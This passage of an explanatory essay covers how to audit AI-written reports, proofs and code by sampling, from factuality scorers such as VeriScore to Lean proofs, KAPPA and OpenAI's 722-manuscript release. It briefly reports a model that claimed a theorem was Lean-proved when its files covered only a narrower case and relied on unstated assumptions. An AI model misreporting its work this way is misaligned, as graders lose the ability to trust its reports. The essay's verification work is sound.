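The grader, or a language model working for her, takes five steps:

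1. She splits the paragraph into single statements. The first sentence gives two, one about sales in 2025 and one about the comparison with 2023.
2. She rewrites each statement so that it makes sense alone. "Twice as many as in 2023" becomes "Norland's sales of electric bicycles in 2025 were twice those of 2023."
3. She drops what nobody can check, such as the joy of riding. Many graders also drop hypothetical statements, so the forecast goes too, although an investor may care about it more than anything else in the paragraph.
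4. She searches for evidence on each remaining claim.
5. She decides whether the evidence supports the whole claim, contradicts some part of it, or does neither.

| Claim | What she finds | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Norland sold 48,000 electric bicycles in 2025 | Industry figures with the same number | Supported |
| Its sales in 2025 were twice those of 2023 | Industry figures of 30,000 for 2023 | Contradicted |
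| Its government introduced a €500 subsidy in 2024 | The text of the law | Supported |
| The subsidy caused the rise in sales | Articles that mention both but don't connect them | Inconclusive |

Two of the four claims have support, so the paragraph's factual precision is 50%. That figure treats the inconclusive claim as a failure, as most automatic scorers do. In *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024), people compared 320 claims by language models with search results. The results supported 55% of the claims, contradicted 3%, and were inconclusive for the other 42%. So when a claim is "unsupported", it is usually because the search found no good evidence, and the claim may well be true.

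A model could reach perfect precision by writing one safe sentence, so researchers also measure recall. If C is the number of claims in a response and S the number with support, then

precision P = S/C

recall up to K claims R = S/K, or 1 if S is larger than K

F1@K = 2PR/(P + R)

*FACTREASONER* (Marinescu, Bhattacharjya and colleagues, 2025) gives these definitions. K is the number of supported claims needed for 100% recall, and researchers usually set it to the median number of claims in the answers they are comparing. If K is 5, the Norland paragraph has a recall of 40% and an F1@K of 0.44.

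*VERIFASTSCORE* (Rajendhran, Zadeh and colleagues, 2025) calculates recall differently, dividing the total number of claims, supported or not, by K. The same paragraph would then have a recall of 80% and an F1@K of 0.62.

### FActScore, SAFE and their successors

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) introduced the measure in *FActScore* for biographies of people with a Wikipedia page. An average ChatGPT biography had eight sentences and 35 atomic facts. They scored atomic facts rather than sentences because 40% of sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts. Freelancers checked the facts against Wikipedia for $4 per biography, and ChatGPT's precision was 58%. Min and colleagues also built an automatic version. They acknowledge that the score weights every fact equally and ignores omissions.

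In 2024 Wei and colleagues published SAFE, which uses Google Search instead of Wikipedia, rewrites each claim to stand alone and removes irrelevant ones. Zhao and colleagues compared SAFE and FActScore with human verdicts on 786 facts. SAFE agreed with the humans 84% of the time and FActScore 70%. FActScore did worse mainly because true facts are often missing from a person's own Wikipedia page. But SAFE took 29 minutes and cost $0.49 per response, compared with 40 seconds and $0.02 for FActScore. Zhao and colleagues' method looks in Wikipedia first and searches the web only for facts it can't find there. It agreed with the humans 89% of the time and cost $0.07 per response.

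Song and colleagues found that SAFE often splits text too finely. From one statement about a museum, it extracted four claims: that Longwood House is a place, that it is a Napoleonic museum, that it is one of the best such museums, and that it is one of the best in the world. Their own method, VeriScore, extracts only claims that describe a checkable event or state, and it uses the neighboring sentences to identify what words like "it" refer to. Human raters preferred VeriScore's lists of claims to SAFE's in 93% of comparisons. Researchers still use VeriScore, but with newer models as judges. For example, *Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses it as its main measure, with GPT-5 as the judge.

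FactReasoner, the method by Marinescu and colleagues, deals with sources that disagree. In one example, one source supports a claim and another contradicts it somewhat more strongly, which gives the claim a 32% chance of being true. A third source that doesn't mention the claim but contradicts the second source raises that chance to 59%.

All these methods depend on a list of claims that accurately reflects the text. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two of the researchers compared 410 extracted claims with the original text. Only one claim misstated the text, and 13 others made no sense without their context. But mistakes at this stage are hard to notice later. *DecMetrics* (2025) points out that if the splitting model turns a false statement into a true claim, the checker will confirm it and the text will get credit for a fact it never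 stated.

### Estimating precision from a sample

The grader has to split the whole report into claims to get a complete sampling frame. But she only needs to search for evidence on the claims she draws, and that search is most of the work. She should merge duplicate claims before drawing the sample, because otherwise a single mistake about Longwood House might count four times.

Suppose she draws 120 of the market study's 600 claims at random and finds support for 96. Her estimate of its precision is 80%. With n claims drawn from N, the standard error is

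√[(1 − n/N) × P(1 − P)/(n − 1)]

which is 3.3 percentage points. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors gives a 95% confidence interval from 74% to 86%. (With only a few errors in the sample, she would need the exact calculation.) The report therefore contains between about 440 and 520 supported claims, from which she can also calculate its recall.

Precision is rarely the same throughout a text. When Zhao and colleagues asked GPT-4o for biographies of different lengths, precision fell from 94.5% at 100 words to 90.5% at 500. Their experiments suggest that the model ran out of facts it could recall reliably and turned to ones it recalled less reliably. Min and colleagues also found more errors toward the end of a biography. A grader who checks only the first two pages of a report will therefore probably overrate it, even if she makes no mistakes.

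### Claims that share a source

Checking 120 random claims is slow because she has to find and read so many sources. Suppose the 600 claims come from 60 sources, ten from each, and she needs ten minutes to find and read a source and one more minute to check each claim against it. Her 120 claims would come from about 54 sources and take 11 hours to check. If she instead drew 12 sources at random and checked all ten claims from each, she would check the same number of claims in four hours.

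A model that misreads one source can get many claims wrong at once, so checking every claim from a sample of sources is less reliable than checking the same number of claims sampled individually. The same is true of sampling whole paragraphs.

Say that six of her 12 sources have no unsupported claims, and the others have 8, 5, 3, 3, 3 and 2. That is again 24 of 120, or a precision of 80%. To find the standard error, she treats each source as one observation. She calculates the precision for each source separately and takes the variance s² of those 12 numbers, which is 0.065. If she drew g of G sources, the standard error is

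√[(1 − g/G) × s²/g]

or 6.6 percentage points. With only 12 observations she should multiply it by 2.2 instead of 1.96, so her interval runs from 65% to 95%. It is more than twice as wide as before, although she checked the same number of claims and found the same number of errors.

The *design effect* is the variance of an estimate divided by the variance it would have with the same number of claims drawn singly. Here it is about 4, so her 120 claims are worth about 30 independent ones. For planning, survey statisticians use the formula

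design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of claims she checks per source and ρ is the correlation between errors in claims from the same source. In this example ρ is 0.34. If it were zero, the design effect would be 1 and she would lose nothing by checking whole sources. If it were 1, ten claims from a source would tell her no more than one.

Checking by source can still be a good use of her time. The table assumes that ρ is 0.34.

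| Plan | Claims checked | Hours | Worth this many independent claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 single claims | 120 | 11 | 120 |
| 12 sources, ten claims each | 120 | 4 | 30 |
| 17 sources, four claims each | 68 | 4 | 34 |
| 22 sources, one claim each | 22 | 4 | 22 |

With four hours, she does best to check about four claims per source. In general, the best number is roughly √[(time per source ÷ time per claim) × (1 − ρ)/ρ].

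She won't know ρ beforehand. The correlation of about 0.1 that Zhao and colleagues measured between adjacent errors is a poor guide, because GPT-4o wrote those biographies without any sources to misread. The correlation could be much higher in a report built from documents. Checking a few sources first would give her a rough estimate of ρ.

Likewise, researchers who compare models need to sample many responses more than they need to check many claims in each one, because a single mistake can make many claims in a response wrong. For example, a model that confuses two people with the same name will get most of a biography wrong.

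### How good the automatic scores are

Most published precision figures come from software rather than people. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) tested how reliable those figures are while trying to reproduce five methods for training models to be more factual. Two of the researchers labeled the same 300 claims without seeing the verdicts of VeriScore, the software being tested. They took at most one claim from any response, which avoids the clustering problem. Where the two agreed, 97% of VeriScore's acceptances were correct, but only 65% of its rejections were.

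So about a third of the rejected claims had support, and the score is too low. If those rates held for every text, a score of 80% would mean a true precision of about 85%, and a score of 35% would mean about 57%. The score is furthest off for the worst texts because they have the most rejected claims. These corrections are rough because the two annotators disagreed on about a fifth of the claims, probably the difficult ones.

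Another fault makes the scores too high. VeriScore gives credit for any supported claim, even one that has nothing to do with the question. One model, asked for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez, replied that it had no information about him and then explained what garden designers do. The answer scored 0.93 out of 1 for factuality. When Amatya and colleagues removed irrelevant claims, precision fell by 4 to 7 points on biographies and by 11 to 15 on other factual questions, leaving aside a model that answered in a word or two. The true drop is probably smaller, because annotators agreed with only 55% of the removals they checked. A producer can exploit this by padding a report with easy facts, which lowers the share of its claims that are wrong.

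Several choices that a reader of the score never sees also affected the results:

- Two runs of the software on the same response produced identical lists of claims less than half the time.
- Checking biographies against the person's Wikipedia article instead of the web lowered precision by about 20 points and changed the ranking of the models.
- Including different models in the comparison changed K, which could move F1@K by more than 0.1 for identical responses.

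Each of the last two choices mattered more than any of the five training methods, none of which made the model substantially more factual in the common test. The study used a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, so the methods might do better on larger ones, but the problems with the measure don't depend on the size of the model that wrote the text.

Faster scorers add some error. VeriScore takes 100 seconds and about 60 calls to models and search engines to score a typical response. Rajendhran and colleagues trained one model to extract and judge all the claims in a single pass, which is 6.6 times as fast. Its scores had a correlation of 0.94 with VeriScore's for whole models, but 0.80 for single responses. It also missed 15% of the claims VeriScore extracted and gave a different verdict on another 18%. It is a reasonable choice for ranking models, but less so for deciding whether to trust a particular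 report.

Human experts aren't a perfect standard either. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) asked specialists with PhD-level knowledge to check research reports on questions the specialists had posed themselves. Each specialist checked 40 claims per report, because a report can contain hundreds and a single claim can take hours to verify. The researchers hid some claims among the 40 that they already knew to be true or false, and four fifths of these hidden claims contained planted errors. The specialists judged only 60.8% of the hidden claims correctly. Even if they misjudged every true one, they must also have misjudged at least about a quarter of the planted errors.

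They were much more accurate when they reviewed an AI system's verdict and reasons than when they judged claims without them. After four rounds with increasingly capable systems, their accuracy on the hidden claims reached 90.9%. For a grader with a small sample, this suggests having a model collect the evidence and argue for a verdict on each claim before she decides.

### Citations

A report with references seems easier to check, because the grader can open each source and see whether it supports the claim. *DR³-Eval* (2026) scores reports by the share of claim–source pairs in which the source supports the claim. *DeepResearchEval* (2026) objects that this check skips uncited claims and can't tell whether the source is right. A report that accurately cites a bad study would therefore get full marks.

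*CompareDR* (2026) therefore has its checker answer separately whether the cited source supports the claim, whether the claim is true, and what the answer means for the reader's task. In the Norland paragraph, the model might have cited a newspaper that did say sales had doubled, in which case the source would support the claim even though the claim was false.

Some reports cite sources that don't exist. In October 2025, Deloitte Australia agreed to refund part of the A$440,000 that the Australian government had paid for a report on automated penalties in the welfare system, according to the Associated Press. It did so after a university researcher noticed that the report cited nonexistent academic papers. The report also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte had used a language model for part of the work. The government department said that the corrected report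 kept all its recommendations, so the bad references apparently supported nothing essential, but they gave readers a reason to doubt the other 200 pages.

Checking a sample would probably have caught this. According to Ars Technica, the corrected version listed 127 sources instead of 141. If the 14 missing ones were the bad ones, a reviewer who looked up 25 references at random would have had a 94% chance of finding at least one. Checking whether a paper exists takes only a minute or two, so the reviewer could have looked up all 141 in an afternoon. Sampling makes more sense for checking whether each source says what the report claims, which takes longer.

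### What the list of claims leaves out

Suppose 588 of the market study's 600 claims are true, a precision of 98%. The study recommends building a bicycle factory in Norland because the market is worth €400 million a year. That figure is one of the 12 false claims, and the market is actually worth €40 million.

A sample of 120 claims has a 20% chance of including the false figure. Even if the grader draws it, the error lowers her estimate by less than one percentage point, because it counts the same as a wrong street name. Her estimate would still be close to the true 98%, and an investor who relied on that estimate would lose his money.

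*All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others* (2025) gives a simpler example, in which two responses answer a question about the planets. One says that there are nine, and the other gives the right number but mixes up the order of Earth and Venus. Both get the same high score, although only the first gets the answer wrong.

The grader can avoid this by starting from the recommendation. If the recommendation depends on 15 claims, she checks all 15 and uses her other 105 checks on a random sample of the remaining 585. She should report the two results separately. Huang and colleagues also favored important and risky claims when they chose 40 per report. This is sensible for finding serious errors, but the raw share of errors among such claims isn't an estimate of the report's precision.

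She also has to check the reasoning. The factory could be a bad idea even if all 15 claims are true, for instance because existing factories can already meet demand. The step from the claims to the recommendation isn't an atomic claim, so no splitting method will list it, and she has to add it herself.

Splitting can lose smaller pieces of reasoning too. For *VERIFACT*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had four annotators examine 451 facts that SAFE had extracted. About 13% were incomplete, and half of those had lost a condition. One response said that the price of gold could drop by 20–50% or more if demand for gold jewelry disappeared, but the extracted claim mentioned only the drop. The lists of facts also left out an average of 1.2 causal or time relations per response. Liu and colleagues use several language models to find and repair such gaps.

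The difficulty is partly unavoidable. *TriQua* (2026) explains that a claim with all its conditions attached is no longer a single piece of information, but may be impossible to judge fairly without them. *TriQua* keeps a short core statement and attaches the conditions as separate labels, so a checker can mark the core as right and one condition as wrong.

Omissions are harder to find, because a sample of the report's claims can't reveal what the report leaves out. Every claim in the market study could still be true if the study never mentioned that Norland plans to ban electric bicycles from its city centers. To catch such an omission, the grader needs a second list, of facts that a good report on the subject should contain. She can then check what share of them the report covers. Recall up to K can't replace this list, because it counts supported claims regardless of which facts they cover.

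In *Beyond Precision*, Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026) build the second list automatically. They retrieve documents on the question, extract facts from them, and have a language model rate each fact from 1 to 5 on both relevance to the question and importance to the topic. They rescale each rating to run from 0 to 1 and add the two to get the fact's weight, so a fact rated 5 on both has a weight of 2 and a fact rated 2 on both has a weight of 0.5. Suppose the list has one fact of weight 2, the planned ban, and four of weight 0.5. A report that covers only the four minor facts has an unweighted recall of 80% but a weighted recall of 50%.

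Jafari and colleagues tested six models and found that they were generally better at covering the few most important facts than the full list. They also conclude that the models do better on precision than on recall, although three of the six had higher recall than precision on one of the three sets of questions.

The second list can have gaps too. Jafari and colleagues acknowledge that missing or poor documents distort their recall scores. *MAD-Fact* (2025) takes its list from the answers of several strong models and gives more weight to facts that more of them mention. If none of those answers mentions the planned ban, it won't be on the list, and a report that omits it will lose no marks.

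## Proofs whose structure lets a checker choose steps

A list of a report's claims can leave out the reasoning that connects them. A mathematician can avoid this by writing a proof as a list of every inference and the facts each one uses. A checker can then judge any step on its own. If the proof is in a formal language, a computer can check every step, and people only have to read what the computer can't check.

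### Numbered steps in levels

In the 1990s the computer scientist Leslie Lamport proposed in *How to Write a Proof* that mathematicians write proofs as outlines. Every step has a number, states its claim in full, and lists the assumptions and earlier steps it relies on. A step that isn't obvious has its own proof underneath, in the same format. The reader starts with the top-level steps and reads the proof under a step only if she doubts the step.

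The table proves in this way that n³ − n is divisible by 6 for every whole number n.

| Step | Claim | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | n³ − n = (n − 1) × n × (n + 1) | Multiply out the right side |
| 2 | The product in step 1 is even | One of n and n + 1 is even |
| 3 | The product in step 1 is divisible by 3 | Steps 3.1 to 3.4 |
| 3.1 | This is true if n = 3k for a whole number k | n is a multiple of 3 |
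| 3.2 | This is true if n = 3k + 1 | n − 1 = 3k |
| 3.3 | This is true if n = 3k + 2 | n + 1 = 3k + 3 |
| 3.4 | Steps 3.1 to 3.3 prove step 3 | Every whole number has one of these three forms |
| 4 | n³ − n is divisible by 6 | Steps 1 to 3, and 2 and 3 have no common factor |

A reader who finds step 3 obvious can skip the four steps below it. If she wants to check only step 3.2, she needs only the assumption that n = 3k + 1. She can judge step 4 without knowing whether steps 1 to 3 are true, because she only has to decide whether the theorem follows from them.

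The proof includes a separate step, 3.4, stating that the cases are complete. If the writer had forgotten the numbers of the form 3k + 2, both remaining cases would be correct, but step 3.4 would be false, and a random sample could include it.

Numbering the steps lets the reader use what she already knows, though the chance of drawing a single fatal step is still b/n. Suppose the 400-step argument has 25 top-level claims, each with a 16-step proof, followed by a short derivation of the conclusion. If she knows 22 of the claims from textbooks, she only has to read the proofs of the other three. Those 48 steps take eight hours, which leaves her two hours to check the derivation. An error in a proof she skipped can't make the conclusion false, because the claim it was meant to prove is true anyway.

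She has then covered everything the conclusion depends on, without sampling. If she knew none of the 25 claims, she would have to read all 400 steps or sample them as before.

Lamport advised writers to expand a proof until the lowest steps are obvious and then go one level further. Few people have the patience for this, but a language model can do it in minutes. However, a model may change the argument when it turns somebody else's prose into an outline.

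### Language models as judges of single steps

In *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?*, Gupta, Slivinski and colleagues (2026) tested a system in which one model rewrites an answer as small steps with reasons and other models judge each step. If the judges accept every step, the system certifies the answer. Otherwise it tries a limited number of repairs and then declines. All the models were fairly small, and anyone can download them.

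The table shows results for the "strong" configuration on graduate-level science questions (GPQA), competition mathematics problems (AIME) and easier mathematics problems (MATH-500).

| Test set | First answers that were right | Attempts certified | Certified answers that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 56% | 35% | 88% |
| AIME 2025 | 49% | 21% | 95% |
| MATH-500 | 97% | 87% | 98.5% |

The certified answers are much more reliable on the two harder sets, but the system certifies only a minority of attempts there. Many of the other attempts failed for technical reasons rather than because the system declined to certify an answer. Of the 90 AIME attempts, 19 ended in a certified answer, two in a recorded decline and 69 in a runtime error, so the 95% for AIME is based on only 19 answers.

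With step checking, the system wrote about as much text for each GPQA problem as a model would in eight or nine separate attempts at solving it. Gupta and colleagues therefore compared it with a vote among eight attempts that gives an answer only when enough of them agree. When both methods answered 35% of the questions, the vote was right 83% of the time, about five percentage points less often than the step judges. The 95% interval for the judges' advantage runs from −8 to +18.5 points, so the experiment doesn't show which method is better. A vote among 30 attempts was right 93% of the time on 41% of the questions, but it used about 1.6 times as much text, counting both input and output.

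Voting on answers doesn't help with a proof whose conclusion is known in advance, because all the attempts would end with the same statement. Voting also can't show whether the reasoning is sound. Gupta and colleagues had another language model audit the 105 certified GPQA arguments without the answer key, and it rejected 25 that had reached the right answer. Some of those rejections may be mistakes, because the model saw a shortened version of each argument and no human expert reviewed its verdicts.

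A declined answer was often not evidence against the argument. In a separate run with a smaller configuration, the system finished work on 88 problems, but for 52 of them it never produced a valid list of steps for the judges to read.

Measuring how well a judge recognizes wrong steps requires proofs with known errors. Some collections, such as Hard2Verify, use steps that mathematicians labeled by hand, and others use papers whose errors led to a correction or a withdrawal. A third method is to insert errors into sound papers. *K2-Horizon* (2026) calls this effective but warns that the inserted errors can be ones that nobody would make in practice. It also finds that models tend to confuse important errors with harmless typos, since both may involve only a couple of symbols.

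Withdrawn papers contain real errors, but only ones that somebody noticed, so they can't show how well a judge recognizes errors that escape everyone.

Asking similar models to review a proof again may not help much. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes a manuscript in which GPT-6 Pro had repaired an earlier error. Three further reviews by ChatGPT and OpenAI's coding tool Codex found nothing wrong, but OSVerify, the screening method for proofs, then found another error that invalidated the proof.

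### What Lean checks

In Lean, the writer states a theorem and its proof in a formal language. A small program called the *kernel* then checks every step by fixed rules and accepts the proof only if all the steps are valid, however long the proof is.

*KAPPA* (She and Wang, 2026) gives an example with two lemmas. The first is that a² + b² is at least 2ab, and Lean accepts a proof based on the fact that (a − b)² can't be negative. The second is that x² is at least x for every real number x, and the argument given is that x and x − 1 "always have the same sign". A hurried reader might accept this. Lean can't accept a proof of it, because the lemma is false when x is 1/2, and their software also proves in Lean that it is false.

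Large projects usually start from a *blueprint*, a document in ordinary mathematical language that links each numbered result to its Lean version. Its dependency graph shows which results have proofs and which still need one. For the paper with eight lemmas and ten theorems, a blueprint might show that theorem 3 has a Lean proof but relies on lemma F, which doesn't have one yet. A mathematician can work on lemma F using only its statement and the statements of the results it needs, just as a reader of Lamport's outlines can check one step alone.

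### What people still have to read

Once the kernel has accepted a proof, a person still has to make sure that it proves what the reader wants to know.

| What to read | What could be wrong | How to find out |
|---|---|---|
| The statement | It covers fewer cases than the paper's theorem, or says something else | Compare it with the paper, condition by condition |
| The definitions | A familiar word has an unusual meaning, or nothing fits the definition | Read each one and look for an example that fits |
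| The axioms | The writer has added an assumption that makes the proof easy | Ask Lean for the axioms behind the theorem and look for any beyond the three standard ones |
| The gaps | The writer has put the word "sorry" in place of a proof | Ask Lean whether the theorem depends on one |

It is easy to miss when nothing fits a definition. For example, any theorem about whole numbers that are both even and odd is true, because no such numbers exist. In one of She and Wang's examples, the software defined a Brownian bridge, a random process, by its properties without constructing one. If no process had those properties, the theorem would be true but apply to nothing. The software therefore has a person confirm that the properties are the standard ones and that such a process exists.

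Mistakes in formal theorem statements are common even in careful work. For *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026), researchers wrote 50 theorem statements in Lean by hand and reviewed them. AI audits then found mistakes in 11 of them, which the researchers confirmed and fixed. In seven other cases, the audits found that the published paper had left out an assumption, usually a trivial one, that its theorem needed to be true. FormalConjectures, a larger collection, has 3,604 statements and has needed 511 fixes, about one for every seven statements.

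The grader has an advantage here because there are few enough statements for her to read them all. An earlier OpenAI release, described in OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, came with a Lean proof of every argument. According to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, a person checking the translation has twelve statements to read. The main files contain no "sorry", no added axioms, and no use of a command that lets Lean trust the output of compiled code without the kernel checking it. Anyone can repeat these checks, and the release includes files for rechecking the proofs with a second, independent kernel.

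The kernel checks every step of a Lean proof and hardly ever misses an error, so there is no reason to sample the steps. The chance of finding a fatal error in the statements and definitions is the reader's sensitivity. The 11 mistakes that got past the reviewers of the *Annals* statements suggest that this sensitivity may be well below 100%, so a second independent reader is a good use of the time the kernel saves.

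A Lean proof also doesn't guarantee that the argument in the accompanying paper is right. After Hansen's team showed that the Lean code for the Navier–Stokes result doesn't match the written proof, OpenAI replied that its models may have found two different proofs, according to Hindustan Times. If so, the code supports the theorem, but anyone who wants to reuse the paper's method still has to check the paper.

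### KAPPA: following the paper's own proof

She and Wang's software, KAPPA, tries to keep the paper and the Lean code together. It takes each numbered result in a paper through four stages, using a separate language model agent for each:

1. The first agent writes the statement in Lean and lists the steps of the paper's proof.
2. The second compares this draft with the printed text before anyone tries to prove it. The software stores a fingerprint of the statement, so any later change will show.
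3. The third proves the steps in Lean along the route the paper takes. It may not replace a bad step with a different argument.
4. The fourth compiles everything again and checks the axioms, the gaps and the fingerprints.

Each result receives one of four verdicts.

| Verdict | What it means | What a person still has to check |
|---|---|---|
| Verified unconditionally | Lean accepts the paper's proof | The statement |
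| Verified conditionally | Lean accepts the proof if certain listed facts are true, such as a theorem cited from elsewhere | The statement and the listed facts |
| Issue recorded | A second agent has confirmed a problem in the statement or proof, with a Lean counterexample if possible | The step at fault and the evidence |
| Unfinished | KAPPA reached no conclusion, for example because Lean's library lacks the necessary theory | The whole proof |

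She and Wang tested KAPPA on 42 results in seven papers. They wrote four of the papers themselves, planted problems in them and prepared answer keys. Of the 19 verdicts on these four papers, 17 matched the key or an alternative it allowed.

The other three were published statistics papers whose authors had later corrected them. KAPPA received the versions from before the corrections and had no access to the internet. It found the published error in all three, at the step the authors' correction names:

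- A paper on comparing forecasts claimed that a certain e-value averages at most 1 whenever the user decides to stop. This is false for forecasts more than one period ahead. KAPPA built a counterexample from a single coin toss, in which the average is 5/4.
- In a paper on random variables with extreme values, the proof dropped a term that is never positive and treated the result as a lower bound, when it is actually an upper bound. The theorem is still true, and KAPPA suggested a repair that is shorter than the authors' own.
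- A paper on a simulation method called a corollary "a direct consequence" of a theorem, but one of the theorem's conditions fails in some of the cases the corollary covers. The authors posted their correction seven years after the paper appeared.

Each of these errors was in a single step, so a reader who sampled a small part of the paper would probably have missed it. KAPPA also reported nine problems that no correction mentions, and She and Wang confirmed all nine by hand. Most were missing conditions in rare cases, but two of the theorems were false as printed. Checking a paper took two to three hours and cost $36 to $65.

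She and Wang say that 42 results, each checked once, are too few to estimate error rates. Finding three published errors out of three, for example, would be compatible at the 95% level with a sensitivity as low as 37%, even if the three papers had been drawn at random. She and Wang instead chose papers whose corrections they knew and whose mathematics Lean's library mostly covers. Two of the three corrections may also have been in the language models' training data.

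For comparison, She and Wang gave the three published papers to one of the same models with access to Lean but without KAPPA. The model also found the published errors, and it classified 20 of the 23 results correctly, compared with all 23 for KAPPA. But in six of its verdicts, it relied on an assumption it didn't mention, proved a narrower statement than the paper's, or called steps correct without a Lean proof of them. For example, it reported one theorem as proved, although its files covered only the case where one parameter is smaller than another. She and Wang discovered this only by reading every file. So when a model reports that Lean has accepted its proof, the grader still needs to see the exact statement that Lean accepted.

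### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

The manuscripts that OpenAI released in October 2026 needed two kinds of checking, because only about 42% of the main results have a Lean proof. If each of the 372 families of related results has one main result, roughly 156 main results have a Lean proof and 216 don't.

OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts within a day of releasing them, as Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports. One contained a sign error that invalidated an argument. The other two depended on that manuscript and used a construction that the error invalidated. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts. According to Retraction Watch, the changes included repaired proofs, corrected statements, clearer hypotheses and a fix to one outdated citation. Infobae cites an article in The Conversation saying that flaws had invalidated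 the conclusions of some corrected papers.

A reader who took cited results as given could have checked every step of either of the two dependent papers, found each one valid, and still had no reason to believe the paper's conclusion. In Lean, a proof that uses a construction from another paper needs either a proof that the construction works or a visible assumption that it does. KAPPA would list such an assumption as a condition, so a grader would know to look at the other paper first.

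Accounts differ on who found the errors. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* says that OpenAI reported finding them in an internal audit, while Infobae credits outside experts. The difference affects how many errors are likely to remain. A systematic search of all 722 manuscripts by OpenAI would probably have found many of the serious errors, but if experts came across these errors in the few papers they happened to read, there could be many more.

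Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, told Retraction Watch that he wasn't surprised one error had spread to three manuscripts and that he expects more errors to surface. He thinks OpenAI should have announced the manuscripts with Lean proofs first, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in number theory, his own field, considered seven relevant, and found only one with a Lean proof. The mathematician Álvaro Lozano-Robledo said that even reading the roughly 40-page list of abstracts was overwhelming.

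Opinions of the writing varied too. Infobae reports that Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI slop and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them. Hector Pasten, of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile, noticed that the papers he looked at cited other people's work better. Michael Douglas of Harvard was enthusiastic and said the release began a new era for mathematics and mathematical physics.

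The Association for Human Mathematics, a group that opposes the use of AI in mathematical research, rejected the whole release. The Indian Express' *‘Mathematicians did not ask for this’* quotes the group's call for mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI. Its complaint is mainly about how mathematicians should work and who should decide what they work on, so it would remain even if every proof were correct.

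OpenAI describes the manuscripts as raw research data and acknowledges that some results without Lean proofs may contain errors. It keeps earlier versions public when it makes corrections, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. An auditor could therefore grade a fixed version of the release even if OpenAI kept correcting it.

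### How a random audit could work

Nobody appears to have published an audit of a random sample of the manuscripts. The closest thing to a broad survey is *What the Machine Invented* (Xie, 2026), which examines 38 of the 372 families. But Xie was looking for new mathematical ideas and did not certify the proofs or compile any of the Lean code.

The 11 OpenAI preprints in which OSVerify found mistakes don't fill the gap either, although some of them may belong to the October release. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* lists the Kakeya problem in four dimensions among the preprints' subjects, and Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* lists a solution to it among the release's main results.

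An auditor could divide the 372 main results into two strata. Experts could read the statements, definitions, axioms and any gaps for all of the 156 or so results with Lean proofs. From the other 216, they would draw results at random and read each proof in full, including any other result from the release that it depends on. If they read 59 of the 216 and found all of them sound, they could be 95% confident that at most nine of the 216, or 4.2%, are unsound.

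They would probably find some errors, since Sutherland expects a few of the proofs to have serious ones. Those errors would raise the limit, but mathematicians would have the first sound estimate of how often the proofs without Lean code fail. A mathematician who wants to use a particular theorem would still have to read its proof or wait for a Lean version. OpenAI says it will keep adding Lean versions.

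OpenAI later announced, on October 26, that a model had proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, a framework behind much of modern physics. It has not yet released the 1,147-page proof. Hindustan Times reports that a committee of five physicists wants to be convinced that the proof is correct before releasing it. Withholding it spares other mathematicians from reading a proof that may be wrong, but also prevents anyone outside the committee from checking any part of it, including a random sample.

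## Code can be sampled by part or by input

A grader can check a proof only by reading it, but she can also run a program, which gives her two possible sampling frames. She can list the program's parts, such as functions or code changes, and read a random sample of them to bound the share of the code that is wrong. Or she can run the program on random inputs and check the results to bound how often it fails.

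These two rates can be very different. Suppose a payroll program has 300 functions, and exactly one of them contains a wrong line.

| What the faulty function does | Share of functions wrong | Share of payslips wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Deducts pension contributions at the wrong rate | 0.3% | 100% |
| Miscounts the hours of people at work when the clocks change | 0.3% | Well under 1% |
| Applies a tax rule that no longer covers anybody | 0.3% | 0% |

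Real bugs also vary this much in how often they cause failures. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli) cites an experiment in which researchers removed a program's bugs one at a time. After the first repair, the program still failed on 98% of inputs. The second repair lowered this to 11% and the third to 0.26%, but the next three together lowered it only to 0.08%. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) mentions some large systems in which about a third of the bugs each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

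Someone who only wants to run the program should therefore sample inputs. Anyone who will change it or reuse its parts also needs to know about faults that are harmless today. The outdated tax rule, for example, could produce wrong payslips once another program calls it.

### Testing on inputs from expected use

Suppose the grader draws 200 payslips at random from those the company will have to issue, and the program gets all of them right. The zero-error bound then lets her be 95% confident that the program fails on fewer than 1.5% of such payslips. The program's length doesn't affect this bound, because each test runs whatever code that payslip needs.

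Testing is also much faster than reading. A limit of 0.1% requires about 3,000 clean tests, which a computer may finish in minutes, whereas reading 3,000 proof steps at ten minutes each would take 500 hours. But the grader needs a source of right answers, which testers call an *oracle*. If the company is replacing a payroll program it trusts, the old program can be the oracle. If an accountant has to work out each payslip by hand, testing may take as long as reading.

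The limit applies only to the kind of use the tests represent. Littlewood and Strigini point out that the same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another. Suppose the payroll program gets 20% of night-shift payslips wrong and all others right. It fails 0.2% of the time in an office where 1% of payslips include night shifts, and has a 67% chance of passing 200 tests there. The same program fails 8% of the time in a hospital where 40% of payslips include night shifts.

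As with any sample, the result covers only the version the grader tested, so after a repair she has to test the program again on fresh inputs.

### Forty-eight programs that passed the screen

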